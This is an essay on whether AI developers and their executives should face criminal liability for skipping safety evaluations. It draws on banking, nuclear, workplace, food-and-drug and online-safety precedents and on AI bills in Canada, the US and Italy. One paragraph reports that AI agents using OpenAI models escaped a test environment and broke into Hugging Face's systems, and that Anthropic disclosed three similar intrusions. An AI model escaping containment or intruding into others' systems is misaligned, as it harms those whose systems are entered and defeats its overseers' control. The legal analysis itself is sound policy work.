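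TD Bank and its American holding company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay nearly $1.9 billion. The bank admitted conspiring to launder money, run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme and file inaccurate reports on cash transactions. The holding company admitted only to causing the programme and reporting failures. The programme had looked adequate on paper, so the case suggests that prosecutors can succeed against a company that has a safety policy but underfunds it. The case is weaker evidence of how a judge or jury would interpret "adequate", because the bank pleaded guilty and there was no trial.

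The government charged more than two dozen people, including two bank insiders, over the laundering schemes themselves, but announced no charges against the executives who had kept the budget flat. In January 2026, a former employee pleaded guilty to helping launderers, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026). The people charged had done something wrong by any standard. An AI offence that worked the same way might produce large corporate fines and a few convictions of staff who helped criminals, while the executives who cut the testing budget kept their jobs.

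In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026), a former lawyer who now researches AI liability, cites the crime to which TD Bank pleaded guilty as a precedent for an AI offence. But the offence he proposes would apply only if an AI system caused serious harm, and a company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. He suggests that regulators could deal with missed deadlines and skipped audits without proving anybody's state of mind. The precedent goes further than his proposal, because a bank can be guilty even if nobody has laundered any money.

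### The pardon of Changpeng Zhao

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the pardon by saying that the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao despite "no allegations of fraud or identifiable victims", according to Good Morning America's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder Changpeng Zhao* (2025). A chief executive convicted of openly skipping a bioweapons evaluation could make the same argument if nobody had yet used the model in an attack.

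Leavitt's other reasons were that the case was part of a "war on cryptocurrency" and that prosecutors had sought three years in prison, far more than the sentencing guidelines suggested. She also called the case "an egregious oversentencing", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, although the judge had imposed only four months. Trump said people had told him that what Zhao did was "not even a crime", although it was a crime and Zhao had admitted it.

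The claim about victims is also doubtful. According to CKOM, criminals had used Binance to move money connected to child sexual abuse, drug trafficking and terrorism. Those crimes had victims, even if nobody could trace a particular injury to a missing identity check. Similarly, if a terrorist used an AI model that a company had released after skipping an evaluation, investigators might never establish whether the evaluation would have led the company to hold the model back.

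There is little reason to think the pardon was based on principle. Zhao and Binance had supported the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses, and Leavitt avoided questions about a conflict of interest. Zhao had also admitted that he knew about the duty and put growth first, so the pardon is hard to reconcile with Trump's executive order of May 2025, which favoured prosecuting people who knowingly break important regulations.

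The pardon does show that convictions without fraud are politically easier to attack. Zhao had already served his sentence, so the pardon did not shorten his time in prison. It might still weaken deterrence, because an AI executive with powerful friends may now expect a pardon if nobody can identify a lie or a victim. The executive could hardly seek a pardon for a civil penalty, since the pardon power covers crimes.

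### A nuclear offence that prosecutors rarely use

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to willfully violate many of the rules that govern American nuclear power, even if the violator deceives no one and creates no danger. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, an offender faces up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, or up to 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

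Congress later added an offence for individual directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their components. It applies if a person knowingly and willfully breaks a rule, and the violation significantly impairs an important safety component, such as one needed to shut the reactor down, or could have done so "if undetected". The fine is up to $25,000 for each day of violation. Firms must also display the text of the offence at their sites, which makes it harder for people working there to claim they were unaware of it.

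The words "if undetected" would be useful in an AI law. They allow prosecutors to convict someone whose faulty component an inspector caught in time, but they exclude violations that could never have mattered. A legislature could similarly punish an executive who skips an evaluation if skipping it could have let a dangerous model reach the public. A developer that ran a better test of its own would then have a good defence. Prosecutors would still have a problem, because nobody may know what the skipped evaluation would have found.

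The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seldom needs the criminal law. Its investigators completed 62 investigations in the year to September 2025. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists helping the Justice Department prosecute a single defendant under the act as one of the year's highlights, so such prosecutions are presumably rare.

Violations that investigators consider willful are much more common. In fiscal 2016, they substantiated willfulness in 41 of the 137 cases they closed, and at least three cases led to civil penalties, according to the National Law Review. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* records that in 2019 the agency ordered a company to pay $43,500 for willfully distributing radioactive gun sights without a licence.

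Even deception doesn't always bring a penalty. In 2024, the NRC dealt with the apparent willful falsification of calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. It accepted a company's commitments in a formal order and imposed no civil penalty. People who want to reserve prosecution for liars can't assume that regulators already use deception to decide which cases to penalize.

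The NRC licenses reactors and can stop one from operating. No AI regulator in the United States can do that to a model under the state laws now in force. This difference weakens an argument that opponents of new crimes could make, that AI can be regulated mostly without prosecutions because the nuclear industry is. The NRC's investigators also give priority to crimes that the normal regulatory process may be unable to remedy, and a regulator with no licence to revoke will face such crimes more often.

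### Britain's offence of running an unsafe workplace

Britain doesn't require prosecutors to prove that an employer knew about a breach. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is an offence. Once prosecutors prove that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Courts can impose unlimited fines and sentence individuals to up to two years in prison.

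The law can intervene before a safety breach harms anyone. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London after inspectors found that it had not properly maintained cooling towers in which the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease could grow. The museum argued that prosecutors had to prove that the bacteria had escaped into the air and that people could have inhaled them, but the court ruled that a possibility of danger to the public was enough.

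On that reasoning, a court might convict a developer for exposing the public to a possible danger before anybody had misused its model. The court would still need evidence of a real possibility of harm, and a missing evaluation doesn't provide that evidence. Courts have long experience with bacteria in badly maintained cooling towers but none with untested models.

The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, typically completes a few hundred prosecutions a year and wins most of them. It also issues thousands of notices ordering employers to correct a breach or stop dangerous work. Prosecution is thus an ordinary part of British safety regulation, unlike in the American nuclear industry, but most breaches don't lead to it. Judges in England and Wales set fines partly by the employer's turnover and by the harm it risked, which avoids fining a company the size of PG&E only an hour and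 a half's revenue.

The British act is a good precedent for criminalising safety breaches that involve no deception, but a poor one for requiring that the breach be knowing. An employer who breaches it carelessly commits the same offence as one who does so knowingly, and knowledge mainly affects the sentence. A country that copied the act for AI could prosecute a company whose staff forgot to run a required evaluation, which few people on either side of the American debate want.

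### Deaths and settled rules

The American cases differ in ways that matter for a company that has hidden nothing and hurt nobody.

| Defendant | Deaths before the prosecution | Convicted of breaking the rule? | Charges of deceiving or obstructing officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blankenship | 29 | Yes, by conspiracy | Acquitted |
| PG&E | 8 | Yes, on 5 of 11 counts | Convicted of obstruction |
| SabreTech | 110 | Yes, on one count after appeal | Acquitted of false statements |
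| Zhao | None in the charges | Yes, by guilty plea | None |

All three prosecutions over physical safety followed a disaster. When the jury convicted PG&E, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said that sometimes an event is "sufficiently devastating that a public account must be made". KQED noted that utilities rarely face criminal charges for violating safety laws, and the earlier case it cited involved a pipeline rupture that had killed three people. The ValuJet crash was the first American air disaster to lead to the prosecution of an aviation company. Before the explosion at Upper Big Branch, inspectors had issued hundreds of citations, and Massey had treated the fines as a business expense.

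These prosecutions therefore can't show that charging companies early prevents disasters, because prosecutors did not charge these companies early. They are also a poor guide to how juries would treat a breach that hurt nobody. Even with limits on the evidence, jurors who know that people have died may be readier to convict than jurors who hear only that a test is missing. A prosecutor with a small budget may never bring a case over a missing test alone. If AI prosecutions followed the same pattern, the example company's executives would have little reason to fear charges until somebody had used a model to kill people, when it would be too late for that fear to prevent the deaths.

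The older industries also had settled rules. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors can rely on a federal mine safety regulation only if the government made it through formal rulemaking. A promise that a developer wrote for itself and could rewrite at will would not meet that standard. The money-laundering cases show that a government can sometimes enforce a duty that leaves more to the company's judgement, but banks can use decades of examinations and official guidance to work out what a compliance programme should contain. Binance had hardly any programme, so there was little to dispute. Prosecutors would find it much harder to win a case against a developer that ran a serious evaluation but chose a different method from the one the regulator preferred.

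## Which companies and individuals could be convicted

Changpeng Zhao of Binance knew the rule and chose to break it, so prosecutors could easily decide who was at fault. But at a large AI developer, the people who know a test is missing may never speak to the people who know the law requires it.

Suppose the example company's evaluation team knows nobody ran the bioweapons evaluation. The company's lawyers know the law requires one but assume the team ran it. The chief executive knows only the launch date. A junior employee copies the words "not run" from the team's log into the document published with the model, so the company deceives nobody. Neither the lawyers nor the chief executive reads the document before the release. Who, if anyone, has knowingly broken the law?

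### How a company becomes guilty

An American company is guilty of a crime if one of its employees commits it in the course of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law-review article, traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway. The employee does not have to be senior. The company is guilty even if it had good safeguards, as Slabe points out, because the rule treats the employee's crime as the company's.

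English courts were traditionally much more reluctant to convict companies. If a crime required a guilty mind, prosecutors usually had to show that the guilty person was the company's "directing mind and will", such as a director. In a big company, those people rarely handle the details. Parliament relaxed the test for certain economic crimes in 2023 and has now extended the change to all offences, as the law firm CMS explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

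Since 29 June 2026, a company has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the company's activities. Prosecutors don't have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) warns companies that they can't defend themselves by proving they had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

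### Adding up what employees know

Neither rule easily covers a company whose employees each know only part of the story. The best-known American attempt to deal with this problem is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and willfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that in cash by handing a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a subpoena.

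The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers charged with him. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up information and shouldn't escape responsibility just because no one person understood all of it.

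To convict the bank, the jury had to find more than knowledge. It also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker, yet nobody asked whether the bank should be reporting him.

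Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that courts sometimes combine what different employees know but generally refuse to treat a combination of innocent pieces of knowledge as criminal intent. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling and welcome limits on prosecutions of companies. In their reading, the bank's conviction seems to rest on the head teller's choice not to report. But the jury acquitted her, which is hard to reconcile with that reading, and the appeals court also thought the jury could have found flagrant indifference. The case therefore leaves some room to convict a company without identifying a guilty employee.

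In 2015, the judge in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over its pipeline records refused to dismiss the charges, although prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees together. But at trial, he told the jurors that the company had acted willfully only if an individual employee had.

Adding together what different employees know could stop companies from protecting themselves by keeping employees apart, but it could also treat careless communication as a deliberate breach. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* criticises courts for applying the same doctrine to all corporations, although what knowledge means in practice varies with a company's size and industry. A missed message is more surprising in an office of ten people than in a company of ten thousand.

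Federal prosecutors are now less likely to test the limits of the doctrine. According to Nyquist and colleagues, senior Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. The officials allowed for exceptions, and their policy would not bind a state prosecutor enforcing a state AI law.

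### Who knew at the laboratory?

Whether the example company could be convicted depends on how the offence is worded. If the law punishes anyone who "knowingly" releases a model without a required evaluation, prosecutors probably don't have to show that anyone knew about the legal duty, just as they didn't in the unlabelled acid case. The head of evaluation knows that her team has not run the test. If she also knows that the model is about to be released, she knows every relevant fact, and an American court could attribute her knowledge to the company without combining it with what other employees knew.

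Suppose instead that she thinks the launch is a month away. Her team knows that the model is untested, and the launch team knows that it is public, but nobody knows both. Prosecutors would then have to combine what the two teams knew.

A "willful" offence is harder to prove because somebody usually has to know that the conduct is unlawful, and the company's lawyers may know the rule but think the company has followed it. Prosecutors could try to show flagrant indifference, for example if the company had never asked anyone to check its legal duties before a launch. Their task could be much easier if the head of evaluation had emailed the chief lawyer to say that her team hadn't run a required test, and he had let the release go ahead, because he would have known both the facts and the law.

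| Who | What they know | Enough for a "knowing" offence? | Enough for a "willful" offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluation | Nobody ran the test, and the model is going out | Yes | No, unless she knows it is unlawful |
| Lawyers | The law requires the test | No | No |
| Chief executive | The launch date | No | No |
| The company, in the United States | Whatever its employees know | Probably, through the head of evaluation | Disputed |
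| The company, in England | Whatever its senior managers know | Possibly, if the head of evaluation is one | Probably not |

England's new rule makes a company guilty when a senior manager "commits an offence", but a law that requires developers to test their models places the duty on the company. A manager who fails to arrange the test may therefore not have committed any offence that a court could attribute to the company. Parliament could avoid this problem by making it an offence for a manager to authorise the release of an untested model.

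The company's guilt would not automatically make its head of evaluation guilty. Prosecutors would ordinarily have to show that she helped the company break the rule or agreed that it should. If she asked for six more weeks and her manager refused, she should be a witness rather than a defendant.

The chief executive could not rely on his ignorance if he had suspected that his staff were skipping tests and told them never to bring him bad news.

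### Convicting an officer who did not know

American food and drug law allows prosecutors to convict an executive without proving that he knew about a violation. This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabelled or failed to meet the required standard. The jury couldn't agree whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich.

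An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it. The majority reasoned that customers can't protect themselves against bad drugs, whereas people in the business can at least find out whether they are following the rules. Congress could therefore place the risk on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if he was unaware of any wrongdoing. The majority declined to define which employees this covered and left that decision to prosecutors, judges and juries.

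In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what such an officer has to do. John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore in 1971, and still found signs of rodents there in March 1972. Park testified that he had been told a vice-president was dealing with Baltimore, and that he didn't think he could have done anything more constructive.

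The jury convicted Park on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer could defend himself with evidence that he was powerless to do either. Justice Stewart, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that the law could punish an officer for not taking proper care, but thought the trial judge had in effect told the jury to convict Park if it found him guilty.

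At the example company, the chief executive had the power to insist on seeing the test results before the launch. Under the rule in *Park*, a jury could convict him for failing to do so, even though he knew only the launch date. It probably couldn't convict the head of recruitment, who had no power over the launch.

People who want to limit the crime to knowing breaches reject this result. Justice Murphy gave their main reason in his dissent in *Dotterweich*, where he wrote that "guilt is personal" and objected to convicting a man with no "consciousness of wrongdoing". An executive who thought his staff had run the test did not choose to launch in breach of the law. He may have managed the company badly, but a civil penalty can deal with that.

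The doctrine is less harsh than this objection suggests, at least on the facts of *Park*. Park had been warned in writing that his system was failing, which made it much less reasonable to keep relying on it. But he was fined only $250, and the penalties for other public welfare offences are also small, so these cases are weak precedent for sending an AI executive to prison.

Krook (2026) would go further than *Park*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Krook supports strict liability offences for AI developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. Under such offences, prosecutors would not need to find out who knew what, but careful companies would be convicted along with reckless ones.

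### Naming the responsible officer

A legislature could instead make it harder for executives to remain unaware of violations. Anthropic proposes that every developer's published safety framework identify "the corporate officer primarily accountable for the framework's implementation". The proposal does not include a criminal penalty for that officer.

If the example company had named its chief technology officer as the responsible officer, everyone would have known whom to tell about the missing evaluation. The law could also require that officer to see the evaluation results and a lawyer's list of the company's duties before approving a release. One person would then know both that the evaluation was missing and that the law required it. If the officer approved the release anyway, prosecutors would not need to combine what different employees knew or rely on *Park*.

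A company could name an accountable officer who has a senior title but no power. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer may be blamed for someone else's decision. The law should therefore give the officer the authority to stop a release. If the chief executive overrules the officer, the company should have to record that decision in writing so that prosecutors can tell who made it.

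### Britain's argument over technology bosses

Members of Parliament had a similar argument in January 2023 over the Online Safety Bill, which required internet companies to protect their users. The bill already let Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's demands for information (Global Partners Digital, 2023). Managers could be prosecuted if the company failed to answer, but not if it failed to protect children.

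Two Conservative MPs, Miriam Cates and Sir William Cash, went further, proposing up to two years in prison for senior managers if a company breached its child safety duties with their "consent, connivance or neglect" (Cates, 2023, *Make Big Tech managers personally liable for child safety breaches online*). Cates argued that deaths and accidents in the construction industry had fallen sharply after it introduced personal liability.

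According to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes debates, Cates told the Commons that the companies had "deep pockets" and that only personal criminal liability would make them act before children came to harm. She told members worried about investment that Ireland had passed a similar law without losing any. But Ireland's experience showed little because its regime was not yet established, as the research firm Enders Analysis pointed out in *Online Safety Bill* (2023). The firm called the British plan "practically unworkable" and thought it would not make children safer.

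The campaign group Article 19 feared that tech managers would protect themselves from criminal liability by removing any controversial material that children might see, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *MPs propose criminal liability for tech managers in Online Safety Bill*. An AI executive who risked prison might likewise hold back a safe and useful model, especially if the legal duty was vague.

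PoliticsHome reported that the opposition Labour Party supported the amendment, which put the government at risk of losing the vote. The government promised to write its own version, and Cates and Cash withdrew theirs. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2023), the Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the new offence would cover managers who had "consented or connived in ignoring enforceable requirements". She said it would spare those who had tried in good faith to comply, and she did not mention neglect.

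The resulting offence is in section 138 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A company commits it only if it disobeys, without a reasonable excuse, certain child safety requirements in a formal decision by Ofcom. That decision must find that the company has breached its duty and set out what it has to do. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 138 does not mention managers, but a court can convict them along with the company under the act's general rule on company officers, for example if they consented to the offence.

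This solves most of the problem of divided knowledge, because executives can hardly claim not to know about an order addressed to their company. The offence also requires no deception, so a company that openly defied the order would be as guilty as one that pretended to comply.

The weakness of the British approach is that the first breach is not a crime. The example company could release its model untested and still avoid prosecution by running the evaluation when the regulator ordered it to. That may be acceptable if the company can withdraw the model in the meantime, but not if it has already published the weights.

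The approach may soon matter more directly to AI developers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties and Ofcom's enforcement powers to AI services, but only to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI in certain serious crimes. Ministers must report on their progress by the end of 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

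### What fear might do inside a company

Tsetis, the investor who called corporate fines a line item, bases his case for personal liability on his experience as a co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He says his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night. In his view, a checklist shows executives what to test, but personal liability makes them worry about "what isn't on the list". It also gives them a reason to make sure that staff report problems to them early instead of playing them down.

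Besides Anthropic and xAI, Tsetis has invested in the computing company Positron AI and in Lila, which uses AI for scientific research. He argues that accountability would help AI companies win the public's trust, so he might profit if he is right. As an investor, he would also be much less exposed to prosecution than the executives he wants to hold responsible. His account is one founder's recollection, and he leaves others to decide whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

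Supplements fall under the same federal law as the drugs in *Dotterweich* and the food in *Park*, so Tsetis worked under a rule under which executives can be convicted for violations they didn't know about. For AI, he mainly wants consequences for leaders who know about serious risks, ignore their safety teams or hide problems. But if liability depends on knowledge, executives may decide it is safer not to hear about problems. A legal duty to ask about problems can reduce that temptation.

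Fear can also lead executives to blame junior staff. Junior staff do the work and write most of the messages about it, so they are often easier to prosecute than the people who set the deadlines. In the Bank of New England case, the employees on trial were two head tellers. After the two 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors put only one person on trial, a Boeing technical pilot, and the jury acquitted him. Companies can also earn leniency by identifying the employees involved. An AI offence could limit the risk to junior staff by applying only to people with the power to stop a release.

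Another worry is that companies will stop looking for their own mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents using OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe cites a legal analysis that found the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report this. OpenAI published an account of the incident. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before, caused by a misunderstanding about whether the test environments were sealed.

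An honest misunderstanding of that kind would not be a knowing breach. But a company's lawyers might still advise against searching for problems, because a company that knows about a problem and fails to fix it may commit a crime that it would have avoided by not looking. A legislature could address this by requiring companies to search and giving them a fixed period to correct what they find.

Criminal liability also makes people less willing to talk to investigators. In the United States, an engineer can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate her, although her company has no such right. After an incident, officials may need to know within hours which safeguards failed and whether other models have the same fault. They could promise not to use her answers against her, but prosecutors who later charged her would have to show that their evidence did not come from those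 answers.

Some people may leave safety jobs or refuse to become the accountable officer. None of the four AI laws threatens staff with prison for skipping a test, so there is no direct evidence from AI companies. The effect would probably depend on how much power came with the job. A head of safety who could go to prison for other people's decisions would have a good reason to resign, but one who could stop a release might find the law useful, because she could tell the chief executive that approving it would be a crime.

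### What aviation protects

American aviation has combined criminal penalties with candid reporting for decades. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes.

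Pilots have a further reason to report, because the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence if they break a rule by mistake and report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the regulator has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. People still send in tens of thousands of reports a year. European aviation law also withholds protection for wilful misconduct.

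This kind of protection would not cover the example company's decision to skip a test and pay the fine, but it would let an engineer who discovered that she had run the wrong test report it safely. An offence limited to deliberate breaches fits much better with honest reporting than the rule in *Park*, because if careless mistakes were also crimes, the people with the most useful information would risk the most by sharing it.

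Aviation is only partly comparable. Prosecutions for breaking aviation safety rules are rare, so people may report freely because they don't expect to face charges. Anonymity is also much easier to protect among hundreds of thousands of pilots than in an evaluation team of six. If a report described an unusual failure in a new frontier model, the industry could probably guess which company it came from, and the company could guess who wrote it.

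AI staff would therefore need protection from their employers as well as from prosecutors. Anthropic proposes anonymous internal channels, a ban on retaliation against people who report in good faith, and an exemption from public-records laws for incident reports. These measures would also help an evaluator who wanted to report that her managers had deliberately skipped a test. Aviation's protection for honest mistakes would do little for her, because the violation was deliberate and someone else committed it.

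## Where AI bills and laws draw the criminal line

AI bills, laws and proposals differ on what a crime requires besides a breach. A lapsed Canadian bill required nothing else. Others require a banned technology, a disobeyed order, a real danger or serious harm, and Anthropic has proposed no crime at all. Of these six approaches, only Italy's, which requires a real danger, is in force.

### When the breach is enough

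Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess its risks of harm, take measures to reduce them, and check that the measures worked. Anyone who breached these duties would have been "guilty of an offence". Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the company had lied, endangered anyone or even known about the breach.

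A convicted company would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The example company, with $10 billion in revenue, would have risked a fine of about $300 million for skipping its bioweapons evaluation. The percentage is the same as in the EU, but a criminal court would have imposed the fine. The court could also have fined individuals for these offences, but not imprisoned them.

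A company could avoid conviction by proving due diligence, which in Canadian law roughly means taking reasonable care to avoid the breach. This defence might have protected a company whose staff forgot a test despite a good tracking system, but it could not have protected one that decided to skip the test. It therefore had some of the same effect as a knowledge requirement, except that the company had to prove its care, rather than the state having to prove the company's knowledge.

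The Canadian bill reserved prison, for up to five years less a day, for separate and more serious crimes. One was making a system available, knowing it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about that risk, when the harm then occurred. Another required an intent to defraud the public. A third covered building or using AI systems with unlawfully obtained personal information. The first two are clearly wrongs independent of any breach of the safety rules. The drafters thus accepted part of each side's case, since a company could be convicted for breaking the rules alone, but its executives could be imprisoned only for the more serious crimes.

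The bill's main flaw as a criminal statute was that it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a developer could not tell from the text whether it had any duties to breach. In 2023 the government proposed amendments to name the high-impact categories and to cover general-purpose systems. Parliament never voted on them, and the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

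### A banned activity

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban some AI systems outright. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an individual who "attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions" would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

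The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Separately, all "advanced AI development" would pause until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

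During the pause, the example company would probably commit a crime by training its model, even if it ran the bioweapons evaluation perfectly. After the pause, the agency would presumably require tests, but the sponsors attach the penalties only to the pauses and prohibitions. It is therefore unclear whether skipping a test would then be a crime, unless the model was banned.

It is also unclear what a defendant would have to know. The summary does not mention a state of mind, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the bill before its full text was public. The word "attempts" suggests that a defendant must act on purpose, since people don't ordinarily attempt things by accident, but that requirement might not apply to someone who completes a violation.

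The missing mental-state requirement matters more here than it would for a skipped test. A developer knows whether it ran an evaluation, but it may not know whether its model matches human performance across "a broad range" of tasks until it has trained and tested the model. If the law did not require knowledge, a careful developer could learn from its own tests that it had already committed a crime punishable by dissolution, while a careless one would not find out. The ban may also fail to give fair warning, because the strongest models already match or beat skilled people at many intellectual tasks, and developers and prosecutors could disagree about whether it covers products now on sale.

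### A disobeyed order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a US House bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that would impose criminal liability at a much later stage. A developer that skips an evaluation or misleads the public would face civil penalties, and the only new crime would be defying an emergency order.

As in California, large developers would have a civil duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so if it required a bioweapons evaluation, the example company could not avoid the test by editing its policy. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they were reducing catastrophic risk enough.

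A breach would cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation. If the example company released its model and started the six-week evaluation the same day, the maximum would be about $42 million. If it never ran the evaluation, the maximum would reach $365 million after a year. The penalty would therefore discourage skipping a test much more than running it late. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme, could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

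The same daily maximum would apply to a developer that knowingly made an inaccurate statement, or conveyed "a false impression", in the report it publishes with a new model. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It therefore treats open defiance and lying alike, although someone who deceived a federal agency directly could still face prosecution under existing law.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a particular model. It would have to name the developer and the model, describe the source of the danger, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would also have to explain how.

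The crime covers anyone who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of" such an order. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The civil penalty for the same conduct is up to $10 million per violation, with each day again counting separately. For a company, the criminal provision therefore adds a conviction but little to the financial penalty. It matters most to individuals, and the words "directs, induces, or procures" would cover a chief executive who told engineers to keep the model running but did not operate it personally.

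The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose, audit or report incidents involving catastrophic risks. If Congress passed it, states probably could not enact laws to imprison executives for openly skipping an evaluation.

### A real danger

Italy's parliament told the government in 2025 to create an offence for AI safety failures that put people in danger. That offence, article 437-bis of the criminal code, took effect on 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It punishes people who fail to adopt the required technical safety measures or human oversight for a high-risk AI system, if the failure endangers life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to national security. The draft also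 applied the higher range to dangers to public safety. Tampering with a high-risk system carries between two and ten years, depending on the danger.

The offence does not require a knowing breach. Under the June draft, gross negligence was enough, though it reduced the sentence by a sixth to a third, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*. Before approving the final version, ministers added separate rules for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

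Prosecutors must prove a concrete danger and show that the omission caused it, according to Rinaldini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*, a legal commentary based mainly on the draft. In its explanatory report, the government reasons that criminal law should concentrate on violations that really endanger important interests, not on every breach of a regulatory duty. This reasoning matches the view that criminal law should punish only independent wrongs.

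The example company would probably escape liability, partly because a missing test does not prove that the model was dangerous. The offence also covers only systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, including those for hiring staff, managing critical infrastructure and controlling borders. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because it is powerful. The draft also required measures "suitable for preventing malfunctions" (in translation), but a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen may be working exactly as its user intended. Italy's AI safety crime, though serious, therefore seems not to cover the danger that frontier safety laws are most concerned with.

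Companies can be liable too. Rinaldini puts the fine at 600 to 1,000 "quotas", the units Italian courts use to calculate fines on companies. A quota is generally worth between €258 and €1,549, so the maximum fine is about €1.5 million. That is a tenth of the lower of the EU's two ceilings on fines for providers of general-purpose models. A court can also bar the company from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, though not from operating altogether. Under Italy's general rules, a company can be liable even if nobody has identified the employee who committed the crime, which helps prosecutors when knowledge is spread across many teams.

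Meta objected to the draft decree in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026), a submission to the Italian parliament, arguing that nobody can know in advance which measures a judge will consider suitable. The draft offered no technical standard and no protection for a company that had fully complied with the AI Act. Such a company could operate lawfully in the 26 other member states and face prosecution in Italy. Meta added that Denmark was the only other member state to have introduced criminal provisions for the AI Act, and that those provisions imposed only fines.

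The timing strengthens this complaint. For more than a year before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, Italian prosecutors can enforce a crime of omitting "required" measures, and a defendant could argue that no measure was yet required. Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* reports the same worry among industry observers, who also fear that Italian courts will extend liability to senior executives, as they did after the 2009 Viareggio rail disaster.

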